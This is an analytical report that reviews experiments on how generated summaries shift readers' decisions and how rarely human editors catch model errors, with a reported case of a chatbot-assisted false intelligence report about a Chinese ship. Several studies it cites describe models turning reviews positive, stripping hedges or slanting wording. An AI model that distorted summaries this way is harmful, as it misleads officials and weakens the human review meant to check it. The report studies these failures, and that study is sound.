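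The test measures recall, so its results apply only to questions that the supplied documents don't answer, not to summaries of those documents. If GPT-6.2 Astra behaved as it did in the test and couldn't answer such a question correctly, it would give a wrong answer more often than not.

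## Experiments on people who read generated summaries

When a model changes "likely" to "very likely", the change matters only if it affects what a reader believes or does. Researchers have tested for such effects mainly with shoppers, internet users and people with medical training. Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which senior officials made a decision after reading a generated summary of intelligence.

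### Deciding from a summary or from the original

The simplest test is to give some people the source text and others a summary of it, then ask both groups for a decision. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) did this with product reviews in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios, or language-model summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. Alessa and colleagues also found that the summaries raised the price people were willing to pay by 4.5%.

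According to the paper's abstract, people were 32% more likely to buy after reading a summary. The gap is actually 32 percentage points, which means they were about 62% more likely to buy. The significance test overstates the certainty because it treats every choice as independent, although each person made several. But a gap this large would probably still be significant under a stricter test.

For this experiment, the researchers picked summaries in which a model had turned a negative or neutral review into a positive one. The result therefore shows the effect on readers of a severe distortion, not of an average summary. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), gives the direction of each change for four small or old models. About 4% of their review summaries made a neutral or negative review positive, while 6% to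 21% toned down a positive review to neutral. A typical summary might therefore have had little effect on sales, or even reduced them.

Even at a rate of 4%, someone who read 20 summaries would have a 56% chance of seeing at least one error of this kind, if the errors were independent. Newer models weren't clearly better. In reply to a peer reviewer, Alessa and colleagues reported that Gemma 3 27B changed the tone of 42% of the news interviews it summarised, compared with 22% to 26% for the original four models. They measured tone with another language model, which classified texts as positive, neutral or negative, so a change could be anything from a serious error to a slightly drier style.

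Another reviewer objected that the study had no human-written summaries for comparison. The researchers answered that companies use models at a scale where human summarisers aren't feasible, so what matters is whether the models' errors are acceptable. That is a fair answer for an online shop, but not for a crisis staff, which already has people who write summaries and has to decide whether to replace or supplement them.

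The shoppers also had no other information and no money at stake. More than half of those who read a neutral or negative review still said they would buy the product, so they don't seem to have been very cautious.

### A summary among other sources

Officials usually have more than one text in front of them. The nearest civilian equivalent is a page of search results with an AI summary. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages about four disputed health topics. Some pages had no AI summary, and the others had one at the top or in the middle of the page that stressed either benefits or harms.

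The table shows how far each kind of summary shifted readers' views, compared with people who saw no summary. The shifts are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's views ordinarily differ. Positive numbers mean readers became more favourable.

| What people reported | Summary stressing benefits | Summary stressing harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the topic | +0.25 | −0.27 |
| What they intended to do | +0.09 (could be chance) | −0.21 |
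| Support for related policies | +0.04 (could be chance) | −0.23 |

A shift of 0.25 is modest. If you picked at random one person who had read the benefits summary and one who had seen no summary, the first would be more favourable about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the summary had no effect. When Xu and colleagues compared the two kinds of summary directly, the larger effect of the harm summaries shown in the table could have been due to chance.

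Readers' attitudes changed more than their intentions or policy support. This is mildly reassuring, because deciding to raise an alert is more like supporting a policy than having an opinion. But a small average shift can be enough to change what someone decides if they were already close to a decision.

Putting the summary at the top of the page instead of the middle strengthened its effect on attitudes by 0.17 for harm summaries and 0.10 for benefit summaries, though the second estimate is uncertain. It had no clear effect on intentions or policy support. Which of several texts readers see first can therefore affect their attitudes, but Xu and colleagues didn't test whether the order of facts within a paragraph does too.

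The experiment shows that the other results on the page didn't cancel out the effect of a one-sided summary. It didn't compare a distorted summary with a faithful one. The people without a summary also had less to read, so the summaries may have persuaded their readers partly by giving them new arguments.

Readers may not look at those other sources much. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries and customer reviews, cites evidence that people who see an AI summary are less likely to click on the links below it. It also cites an experiment by Govers and colleagues on summaries of social media discussions, in which readers mistook polarised threads for balanced ones. A summary that understates disagreement in this way could hide the dissent in the Orlem report.

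### Sounding sure and knowing the answer

The example of an official who revises a judgment after reading a report stripped of its hedges rests on the assumption that readers take a flat statement more seriously than a hedged one. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar assumption with 301 people. Participants read a question, a model's answer and its explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The questions came from exams and trivia quizzes, and the models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o.

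People who read the models' ordinary explanations mostly overestimated how often the answers to the exam questions were right. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, rating a right answer above a wrong one only about 59% or 60% of the time, slightly better than guessing. The models' internal probabilities ranked the right answer higher 75% to 78% of the time, so they contained useful information about reliability that the explanations did not convey.

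In a second experiment, each explanation said that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and came in one of three lengths, from a bare statement of about nine words to a paragraph of about a hundred. People's confidence rose with the stated certainty for every model and both types of question. This supports the idea that removing a hedge makes readers more certain, though "I am not sure" is much blunter than the hedges in most intelligence reports.

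Longer explanations also made people more confident, but no better at spotting errors. They rated the right answer highest 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the bare statement, a difference that could easily be chance. In a briefing, a model could make a weak judgement look stronger by writing more about it. For example, a reader might well be more convinced by three sentences on the Orlem brigade's history, even though they would add no evidence about this week's movement.

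Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these cases people were much better at judging whether the model's answers were right. Their own answers to the exam questions did not improve, because most didn't know the subject and a hedge didn't help them find a better answer. They agreed with the model 82% of the time, and when they overruled it they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. An official has more options, such as waiting or asking for another satellite pass, so a hedge could be more useful in a crisis than in the quiz.

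The overconfidence in this study is probably greater than in everyday use. The researchers chose many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly.

### Separating the wording from the information

A summary that turns a bad review into a good one changes both the facts readers receive and the tone. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) try to isolate the tone in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*. They define "rhetorical misalignment" as a failure in which a model presents information in a way that leads people to worse decisions than the information justifies. This can happen even when every statement is true.

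Their theory compares what a person achieves after reading a text with what an ideal reasoner would achieve with the same information:

value lost = average result with ideal use of the information − average result of what people actually do

The formula gives a clear standard, but a reader's failure to meet it doesn't show that the wording is at fault. A tired or badly informed reader would fall short however good the text was. Showing that the wording is responsible requires changing it and keeping everything else the same.

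To describe how people depart from ideal reasoning, Cheng and colleagues use a model that the economist David Grether published in 1980. For a question with two possible answers it comes to

odds after the report = (odds before the report)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

If α and β are both 1, this is Bayes' rule. A person with a β above 1 overreacts to the new report, and one with a β below 1 underreacts. A person with an α below 1 gives too little weight to what they knew before, such as how rarely a rival attacks.

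For the official who starts at 5% and reads a hedged report with a likelihood ratio of 2, Bayes' rule gave 9.5%. If vivid wording raised β to 2, the official's estimate would be 17%. If the wording instead led the official to give the base rate of attacks half its proper weight (an α of 0.5), the estimate would be 31%, almost as high as after the stripped report. These values of α and β are illustrative, and the paper doesn't estimate either for its participants.

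Wording can also change a decision without changing what the reader believes, because people tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains. An official who puts the chance of an attack at 9.5% might raise the alert after reading a paragraph that dwells on the harm of missing one, but not after reading a drier paragraph.

#### What happened with people

Cheng and colleagues recruited 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience and gave them questions from the American medical licensing exam. Participants answered, read an analysis by one of eight models, and could then change their answer. The researchers collected 939 responses.

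Overall, the analyses raised people's accuracy from 45.7% to 57.5%. Averaged across the models, people changed a wrong answer to the right one in about 17% of cases, and a right answer to a wrong one in 2.8%. The rate of right-to-wrong changes was 2.4% with GPT-5.1, zero with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 6.6% with a small Llama model.

The harmful changes don't isolate the effect of wording, because every participant read a model's own analysis and none read a neutral version of the same facts. Some analyses also recommended the wrong answer. Among people who started with the right answer, 10.3% abandoned it when the model was wrong, and 5.6% did when the model was right. Bad advice can't explain the 5.6%, but wording may not explain it either, since people also change their answers just because they get a second look. Among those who started with a wrong answer and read an analysis that was also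 wrong, 17.4% still moved to the right one.

The participants' explanations give some idea of what happened. In one case, a patient had earwax but reported hearing well, and the participant correctly saw no problem. The model then generated a statement that the wax might be causing undiagnosed hearing loss, and the participant switched to a wrong answer. The statement was reasonable, but it drew attention to a danger that didn't matter for this patient. An accurate sentence about what the Orlem launchers could do if armed might mislead a reader in the same way.

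The researchers found signs of deference to the AI as an expert source in 59% of the explanations they coded. Participants wrote these explanations after seeing the correct answers, so some may have been making excuses.

#### What happened with simulated readers

The researchers then used a simulation to hold the facts constant. They split an analysis by Gemini 2.5 Pro into single claims and had a model rewrite each one neutrally. For example, "a perfect match for Gilbert Syndrome" became "consistent with Gilbert syndrome". All the tested models then wrote from these same claims. DeepSeek-V3.1 played two readers of each resulting text, one instructed to reason by Bayes' rule and the other to show common human biases.

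The researchers took different answers from the two readers as a sign that the wording might mislead people. With the facts fixed, the readers disagreed on 1.1% of questions for GPT-5.1 and 0.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but on about 15% for two small Llama models. When the models could choose the facts as well, disagreement rose to 9.9% for GPT-5.1 and 11.6% for Gemini. For strong models, the choice of facts seems to have mattered more than the phrasing.

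I would not put much weight on these figures, however, because the biased reader seems to have been biased whatever it read, which makes it poorly suited to detecting slanted wording. In a check on 60 problems, a model labelled the reader's reasoning as biased in 91% of cases when the wording was neutral and in 92% to 94% when it was slanted.

### A nuclear alert that contradicts the evidence

The experiment closest to this subject tested an alert rather than a summary. For an undergraduate thesis, a student put 113 people through five invented crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, participants saw 25 early-warning indicators and had a minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also received a risk assessment. They believed it came from a language model trained on military material,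 but the student controlled its content.

After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators did not look especially dangerous, but the assessment gave a 67% chance of a launch and recommended a pre-emptive strike. Of the participants whose AI system had been reliable until then, 31.4% launched a strike, compared with 8.8% of those without an AI system and 9.1% of those who had seen the system make one obvious mistake earlier.

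This is a clear case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence points against it, but the groups were small. The percentages fit 11 of 35 people, 3 of 34 and 4 of 44, so the main result depends on the choices of about eight people. About two-thirds of the participants reported no significant relevant expertise. No group received the same advice from a human analyst, so participants may have been deferring to an adviser rather than to a machine.

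The alert probably had more influence than a summary would, because it included a number and instructions, which a briefing paragraph usually doesn't. But participants also had the indicators in front of them and could see that the assessment didn't fit, which someone who reads only a summary can't do.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) includes the comparison the thesis lacked. Cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point and members of the public had to identify a military target with advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets' training appears to make them more likely to use the advice appropriately, though the study could not prove that the training was the cause. Cadets are also decades away from jobs in which they might read a president's briefing.

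### How British officials regarded AI-derived intelligence

Evidence from serving officials is older and mostly consists of what they said. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) is an Alan Turing Institute study for Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. It drew on interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials, followed by a tabletop exercise with 16 senior officials in January 2024. The exercise concerned election security and used invented outputs from a classifier, a program that sorts data into categories, so it didn't test a generated summary either.

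The senior officials examined the AI-derived findings much more closely than they normally would other intelligence. They wanted confirmation from sources they could understand, and were more willing to believe that AI had detected an event than that it had identified its cause. They would have used the findings to start an investigation, but not as the only basis for a high-stakes decision.

This is nearly the opposite of what the nuclear experiment found, for several possible reasons. The officials were experienced, talked to one another and knew that researchers were watching, which Hughes and colleagues acknowledge may have changed their behaviour. They also knew that the findings came from AI. In an ordinary briefing they might not, because the interviewees generally thought that a finished assessment need only say that analysts had used AI, and that even this could be unnecessary if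 AI's role was minor. Officials would then not know which passages to scrutinise more closely.

Hughes and colleagues also describe senior readers as short of time and expected to take the confidence rating in a finished assessment at face value. If a model changed that rating while shortening the text, readers who did so would accept the error. Hughes and colleagues expected officials to ask for less assurance as AI became more familiar, and it has become far more familiar since January 2024. No later study with senior officials seems to have checked whether their caution has lasted.

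### How a crisis might change the effect

The experiments suggest that expertise protects readers unevenly. In the search study, people who knew less about a topic were more easily swayed by summaries that stressed benefits. Knowing more gave no clear protection against summaries that stressed harms, which are closer to a warning about missiles. Medical training did not stop Cheng and colleagues' participants from deferring to a model, although their low scores suggest that many were not experts on the questions they received. A minister who knows a rival government well may likewise know nothing about how one of its missile brigades usually operates.

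Access to other sources probably also reduces the influence of a distorted summary. Shoppers who read a single distorted summary changed their decisions substantially, while people who also saw a page of other search results changed theirs only modestly. The two experiments differ in many other ways, so the search results can't explain the whole difference, but they probably explain some of it. A staff benefits less from having several briefing papers when they come from the same model or the same original report.

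Readers in these experiments could not question anyone about the text. This is a serious gap because officials value the chance to ask questions at least as much as the document. People noticed when generated text expressed uncertainty, which suggests that a hedge left in the final text could prompt an official to question the briefer.

The effect of time pressure is harder to judge because only the nuclear experiment set a tight limit, and it had no comparison group with more time. People who are short of attention tend to rely on whatever is easiest to absorb, which favours the summary. Months of good drafts could also build more trust than four successful exercises did. High stakes might make officials more careful than survey participants, but an official with ten minutes before a meeting may have to act on one page without comparing it with anything else or calling the briefer back.

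## Experiments on people who check and edit generated drafts

Before a senior official reads a generated draft, someone on the staff usually checks it. If these editors reliably found the model's errors, the number of errors it made would matter much less. Researchers measure this with the catch rate, the share of errors in a draft that its human reviewer finds and corrects. They plant errors in a set of drafts, give the drafts to professionals who do such work, and count the errors that remain. The experiments closest to briefing come from medicine, where doctors now edit text that models have drafted.

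### What an editor can see without the source text

An editor can check the claim that the Orlem launchers left "with their warheads" by searching the report for "warheads". But if the draft leaves out a dissent, the editor has no phrase to search for and can find the omission only by reading the report and noticing that the dissent isn't in the draft.

Some hallucinations are almost as hard to spot. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a study of simulated patient records, gives the example of a summary that mentioned a decision to increase a patient's diabetes medication "due to worsening control". The dose had gone up, but a clinician who checked the full record found that this was because the patient had tolerated the lower dose, and that nobody had yet done the repeat blood test. A model could make the same kind of mistake with the intercepted call in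 the Orlem report. It might write that the caller referred to the exercise schedule, which an editor would have little reason to doubt, when the caller only said "the schedule".

Omissions are hard to find even for AI reviewers, which don't get tired. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading models and two commercial review tools. Together the systems found 93 of the errors, and the seven they all missed were deletions.

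Checking a briefing also takes the extra step of opening the source text, and people correct less when correcting is more work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so required an extra step, or if they had a favourable view of AI.

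### Doctors who edited replies to patients

The closest experiment is by Biro and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary for clinicians, 20 primary-care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area received 18 messages from patients, each with an AI-drafted reply that the doctors could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions.

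On average, the doctors missed the errors in two-thirds of the flawed drafts. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed the error in each flawed draft, and only one doctor fixed all four. The medical reference service epocrates reports that the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts without changing a word. In roughly a quarter of the flawed drafts, then, a doctor made edits but didn't fix the error. So a supervisor who sees tracked changes on a draft can't conclude that someone has checked its facts.

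The doctors liked the drafts. In a survey, 90% agreed that they were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

The catch rate is rough because the experiment had only 20 doctors and four flawed drafts, and one unusually subtle error could have lowered it noticeably. All the drafts came from AI, so the experiment can't show whether the doctors would have caught more errors in a colleague's draft. Replying to a patient is also a routine task, and a doctor might read a page about missiles more carefully. But these doctors were editing short texts in their own field, and many aides lack that advantage when they shorten an assessment of a foreign missile brigade.

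*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, reports that the doctors in Biro's experiment caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. This doesn't fit the expectation that omissions are harder to catch, though four drafts are too few to settle the matter. The result is plausible if experienced doctors know what a good reply contains, since they can then notice a missing warning without opening the record. An intelligence editor who knows ICD 203 would similarly notice that a judgement has no confidence level. But if the draft left out one agency's dissent, the editor couldn't tell from the draft alone, because most judgements have no dissent to report.

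The study of clinical notes also cites figures from other experiments. Clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions, which the study calls an optimistic upper bound. Twelve radiologists found an average of 61.8% of missing words in reports, with individual rates from 42% to 92%. Their task was easier because the text itself showed that something was missing, for example when a sentence made no sense without the word "no". The range matters as much as the average, since a night shift has to rely on whichever editor is on duty.

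People can also protect themselves from a bad draft by not using it. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used the computer logs of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used the drafts they were offered only 19.4% of the time. Crisis staff could do the same on a quiet day, but writing from scratch is much less attractive when three papers are due within the hour.

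### How many errors remain after editing

A simple calculation shows what a catch rate of one third would mean for a briefing. The inputs are illustrative. Suppose a one-page draft has 30 sentences, and each has a 2% chance of containing an error, independently of the others. The chance of at least one error on the page is

1 − 0.98^30 ≈ 45%

An editor who catches a third of errors lowers the chance that a sentence is wrong from 2% to about 1.33%. The chance that at least one error reaches the official is then

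1 − 0.9867^30 ≈ 33%

The table gives the result for other catch rates.

| Share of errors the editor catches | Chance that at least one error remains |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| One third | 33% |
| One half | 26% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 89% | 6% |

For the chance of an error remaining on a page to fall below 5%, the editor would have to catch more than nine errors in ten. An official in a crisis also reads more than one page. If ten such pages arrive in a day and the editor catches a third of the errors, about four will get through, and the chance that all ten pages are error-free is about 2%.

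Real errors tend to cluster, because one confusing passage in the source can produce several. More pages would therefore be free of errors than the calculation implies, and the remaining pages would contain more errors each. Many errors would also be trivial, such as a misspelt name. The calculation counts only errors in the sentences on the page, so it leaves out omissions.

Reading time also limits how many omissions an editor can find. Suppose, again for illustration, that a one-page draft condenses a 40-page source, each page has 500 words, and the editor reads 250 words a minute. The draft takes two minutes to read and the source takes 80, so an editor with half an hour can read the draft and 14 pages of the source, or 35% of it. If omitted facts are equally likely to be on any page, an editor who notices every omission in those 14 pages will still find only about a third of the total.

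Editors can go straight to the key judgements, where a dissent probably appears, and an editor who read the source the day before needs much less time. But an aide who wants to be sure has to read the whole source, which takes the 80 minutes that the model was supposed to save.

### What a deadline changes

A short deadline could make editors worse at checking drafts in two ways. They have less time to look things up, and they may become more willing to accept the model's draft. The evidence for the first effect is fairly clear.

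*How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* had people answer medical questions unaided, then again with a system for searching the medical literature. With plenty of time, searching raised the share of correct answers from 36% to 65%. Under high time pressure, the share rose only from 31% to 41%, a gain about a third as large, although everyone had the same sources. The study did not involve AI, so the result concerns only how well people use sources when time is short, which is what an editor has to do to find an omission.

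Whether people also lean more on AI is less clear. The experiment with the most realistic deadlines found that they do. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, asked 40 freelance developers to build web applications with any AI tools they liked, and gave half of them one hour and the other half four. The researchers recorded each developer's steps and estimated how many steps the same work would have taken without AI:

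offloading score = (steps without AI − steps taken) ÷ steps without AI

The score averaged 0.45 with the one-hour limit and 0.31 with the four-hour limit. The developers with less time also reused the tools' output more directly and questioned it less. Developers who offloaded more generally understood their own program less well, although some used the AI to learn about an unfamiliar task and understood the result well. A briefer's poor understanding of a draft may matter as much as any error in it, because an official who asks for the evidence behind a statement depends on the briefer having understood the draft.

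However, relying more on AI is not the same as accepting more of its mistakes. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment by Tatasciore and Loft in which people did accept more mistakes under time pressure. Participants had to accept or reject automated advice on which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission, and they detected fewer errors in the advice when they had 12 seconds rather than 25.

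Several other experiments did not find that time pressure makes people follow wrong advice more often. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 485 people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to give wrong answers to some of them. People who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed it 74.6% of the time without a time limit and 72.3% of the time with 30 seconds per puzzle. But among people who used the chatbot regularly, the limit reduced correct answers to the puzzles it got wrong from 20% to 12%. Part of that drop may come from people who ran out of time, since Shaw and Nave counted late answers as wrong. There also wasn't much room for the limit to make people follow wrong advice more often, since they already did so nearly three-quarters of the time without it.

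In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 people to judge whether two photographs showed the same person. Participants then saw a facial recognition system's answer and could change their own. The system helped them most when they had seen the faces for only two seconds. They struggled to overrule it when it was wrong, but not significantly more after two seconds than after ten. Each person saw only two of the system's errors at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

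In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 trained pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then two weeks later with an AI system's estimate. In about 7% of cases, a pathologist who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing bad advice. A time limit didn't make these errors more frequent, but it made them larger.

The two experiments with soldiers also provide little evidence that time pressure increases deference to AI. Salatino and colleagues had 36 Belgian cadets and officers play drone operators who had 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack. Neither time pressure nor the AI's recommendations had a reported effect on how often participants attacked, though both made them feel less responsible. In *Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint with a very similar design, some of the AI's advice was obviously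 wrong. Participants made the wrong choice more often when the AI recommended it than when they decided alone, and time pressure didn't increase this effect. The two papers may use the same participants, so their results shouldn't be treated as independent.

Researchers disagree about how to read an older luggage-screening experiment by Rieger and Manzey. Salatino and colleagues cite it as a sign that haste leads to over-reliance, while Rosbach and colleagues cite it as a case of reduced reliance.

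Most of these time limits were only seconds long, and most of the tasks involved accepting or rejecting one suggestion. An editor with 40 minutes for a one-page summary is more like the developers, whose habits did change. The safest conclusion is that a deadline reduces how much people check, whether or not it makes them more trusting. Less checking is enough to let an omission through, because an editor who doesn't open the source won't find what the summary left out.

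### Why a better model may get a worse editor

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for a target, as airport staff search luggage X-rays for weapons. The volunteers missed about 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when one image in a hundred did. People who almost never find anything give up sooner on each image and get used to answering "nothing there".

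This effect is a reason to think that the catch rates in these experiments are higher than they would be in everyday use, though its size may be very different for checking prose than for searching a picture. Four of Biro's 18 drafts (22%) were flawed, whereas clinicians who examined AI-written hospital summaries in 2026 found hallucinations in at most 3.4% of them. An editor who has read 50 clean summaries in a row probably reads the next one less closely than the first.

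Editors who grow less watchful as models improve don't cancel out the benefit of a better model. To illustrate, suppose one model makes an error in 20 drafts out of 100 and its editor catches half, so 10 flawed drafts reach the official. A better model makes an error in only 2 drafts out of 100, and its less watchful editor catches a fifth of them, so on average 1.6 flawed drafts reach the official. The official is far better off, though errors fell by 90% in the drafts and by only 84% in the briefings. But a manager who counts on human review to catch the few remaining errors has a problem, because editors catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare.

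### How a draft pulls its editor along

An editor who starts from a draft also tends to end up near it. This is called anchoring, and Rosbach and colleagues describe a common way to measure it, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an editor has read the Orlem report and puts the chance of preparation for combat at 40%. A reassuring draft suggests 10%, and the editor settles on 25%. The editor has moved 15 of a possible 30 points, so the weight is 0.5. The weight would be 0 if the editor ignored the draft and 1 if the editor fully adopted its estimate.

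The pathologists gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own first one, and more when they were short of time. More experienced pathologists relied on it less. Rosbach and colleagues cite other research in which people moved on average about 30% of the way towards advice, and family doctors who assessed cancer risks with AI moved 54% of the way.

Averaging two independent estimates usually beats relying on either, so moving halfway toward the draft would be reasonable if the draft were an independent estimate. It isn't, because the model made it from the same report the editor has read. If the draft sounds calmer than the report, the difference comes from the model's wording and gives the editor no new information about the launchers.

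The pathologists also had an advantage that most editors lack, because they had made their own estimates before they saw the AI's. An editor who reads the draft first never forms a separate view that could conflict with it. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje et al., 2026) found that showing the AI's advice later and only in some cases reduced over-reliance, but people also ignored correct advice more often.

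Anchoring can affect an editor's opinions as well as the text. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used an opinionated writing assistant, a program whose suggestions favour one side of a question. These participants were more likely to argue for the assistant's side, and in a survey afterwards their own views were also closer to it. They were writing with suggestions rather than correcting a finished page, and few of them are likely to have known much about the research on the question. Still, an aide who spends an hour improving a draft that treats the Orlem movement as routine may come to believe that it is, and may then say so when the official asks.

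People also tend to change a draft less when it reads smoothly. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers edited abstracts of scientific papers and changed the AI-written ones less than the human-written ones, by about 63 characters on average. The difference came mainly from qualities of the text, such as readability, rather than from the editors' views of AI. Frequent AI users edited no differently from the other participants. A text that reads well needs less editing, so this result alone doesn't show that anyone missed a fault.

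In an experiment by the software company Atlassian, *AI polish makes it harder to spot problems*, 903 office workers reviewed a draft proposal with two fundamental flaws. Some read a rough version and others read a version that AI had polished. The company concluded that the polish made the flaws harder to spot. In the briefing chain, clumsy sentences in a tired analyst's rough note show the editor where to be careful, and a model that tidies the note removes them.

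### When reviewers do well

People can be very good at finding errors. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test with 200 radiology reports that contained planted omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and left-right mix-ups. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors and less senior doctors caught 80%. In the 30-sentence page example, rates like these would reduce the chance that an error remains from 45% to between 6% and 11%.

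Almost everything in that test favoured the reviewers. The reports were short enough for the fastest reader to check one in 25 seconds, the reviewers were working in their own speciality, and their only task was to find errors. They could probably spot many of the errors without looking at the scan, since a report that describes the left lung but draws a conclusion about the right one contradicts itself.

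Expertise helps much less when the reviewer has another job to do. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. Someone who edits a briefing for length, tone and the minister's preferences is more like these radiologists than like the reviewers who only had to look for errors.

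People should also find errors more easily when they know what the text ought to say. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into medical notes, distinguishes transcribing what someone said from writing the clinical record, which requires judgement about what to leave out. Doctors who check a transcript of their own dictation can remember what they said, and a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence. An analyst who wrote the Orlem assessment would have a similar advantage over an aide who has seen only the summary. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts*, an Australian Army research paper, similarly found that image-recognition AI had no significant influence on simulated decisions to shoot or hold fire in simple situations where people trusted their own eyes. Crisis staff cannot see the Orlem garrison for themselves, so they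 cannot check a summary that way.

Motivation also affects how well people judge AI answers. In another experiment by Shaw and Nave, people rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 20% of the time under ordinary conditions, and 42% of the time when they earned money for correct answers and learned immediately whether each one was right. *Raising the Stakes* (2024) also found that pressure to perform well improved people's use of AI advice, although explanations of the advice sometimes made them trust it too much.

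None of these experiments tested a crisis staff, so their catch rates are at best a rough guide to how well such a staff would catch errors. Its members would have strong reasons to be careful, and some would know the subject well, but they would seldom get the immediate feedback that Shaw and Nave's participants had. An editor who approves a draft that omits a dissent may learn of the omission days later, if at all, and by then will have approved many more drafts in the same way.

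## Cases in which a flawed briefing reached officials

Individual cases can show that a kind of failure happens and how, but not how often. An error in a real staff's briefing becomes known only if someone discovers it and then tells an inquiry or a reporter, so the total number of errors is unknown. Researchers who test editors do know the total, because they plant the errors in the drafts themselves.

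One known failure suggests a total of about two if half of all such failures become public, but about fifty if only one in fifty does. The known cases are also likely to be mostly false alarms. People will inspect a ship that is wrongly reported to be carrying weapons, and may then find the mistake, but nobody will inspect it if the report wrongly says it is carrying grain.

### A Chinese ship and a nuclear cargo

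The case closest to a crisis briefing comes from the 2026 war with Iran. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN on 18 September, Lillis and Cohen (2026) wrote that a false intelligence report had circulated across the US military that spring. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

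An analyst at a special operations command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. CNN, quoted in Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), wrote that the chatbot "fused together" open-source material and secret signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications. Its output wrongly stated that the cargo was for nuclear weapons. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the analyst didn't notice the error and used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which went up the chain of command.

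The military was preparing to intercept the ship, with aircraft in the air and armed personnel getting ready to board, when officials looked more closely at the report. They learned that a chatbot had helped produce it and had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage.

The analyst first used AI to answer a question by combining several sources, which is much more error-prone than condensing a single document. The analyst then used it to reword and format the answer, which models do well. Someone who compared the finished report only with the chatbot's answer would probably have missed the false statement, because it was already in the answer.

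Formal separation would not have prevented any of this, because the analyst was working on a cargo list and people made every decision that followed.

### What remains unknown about the ship

CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. According to ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), it was also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones.

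Nobody has published the chatbot's answer either. It may have stated that the cargo was nuclear, which would be a hallucination. Or it may have stated only that the cargo could have a nuclear use, and that qualification may have been lost when the analyst had the answer turned into a report. The result would have been the same, but an editor would need to look for a different fault in each case.

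The whole account depends on four anonymous sources. The Pentagon and US Special Operations Command Pacific, where the intelligence on the manifest originated, did not respond to CNN before publication. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the region, did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP.

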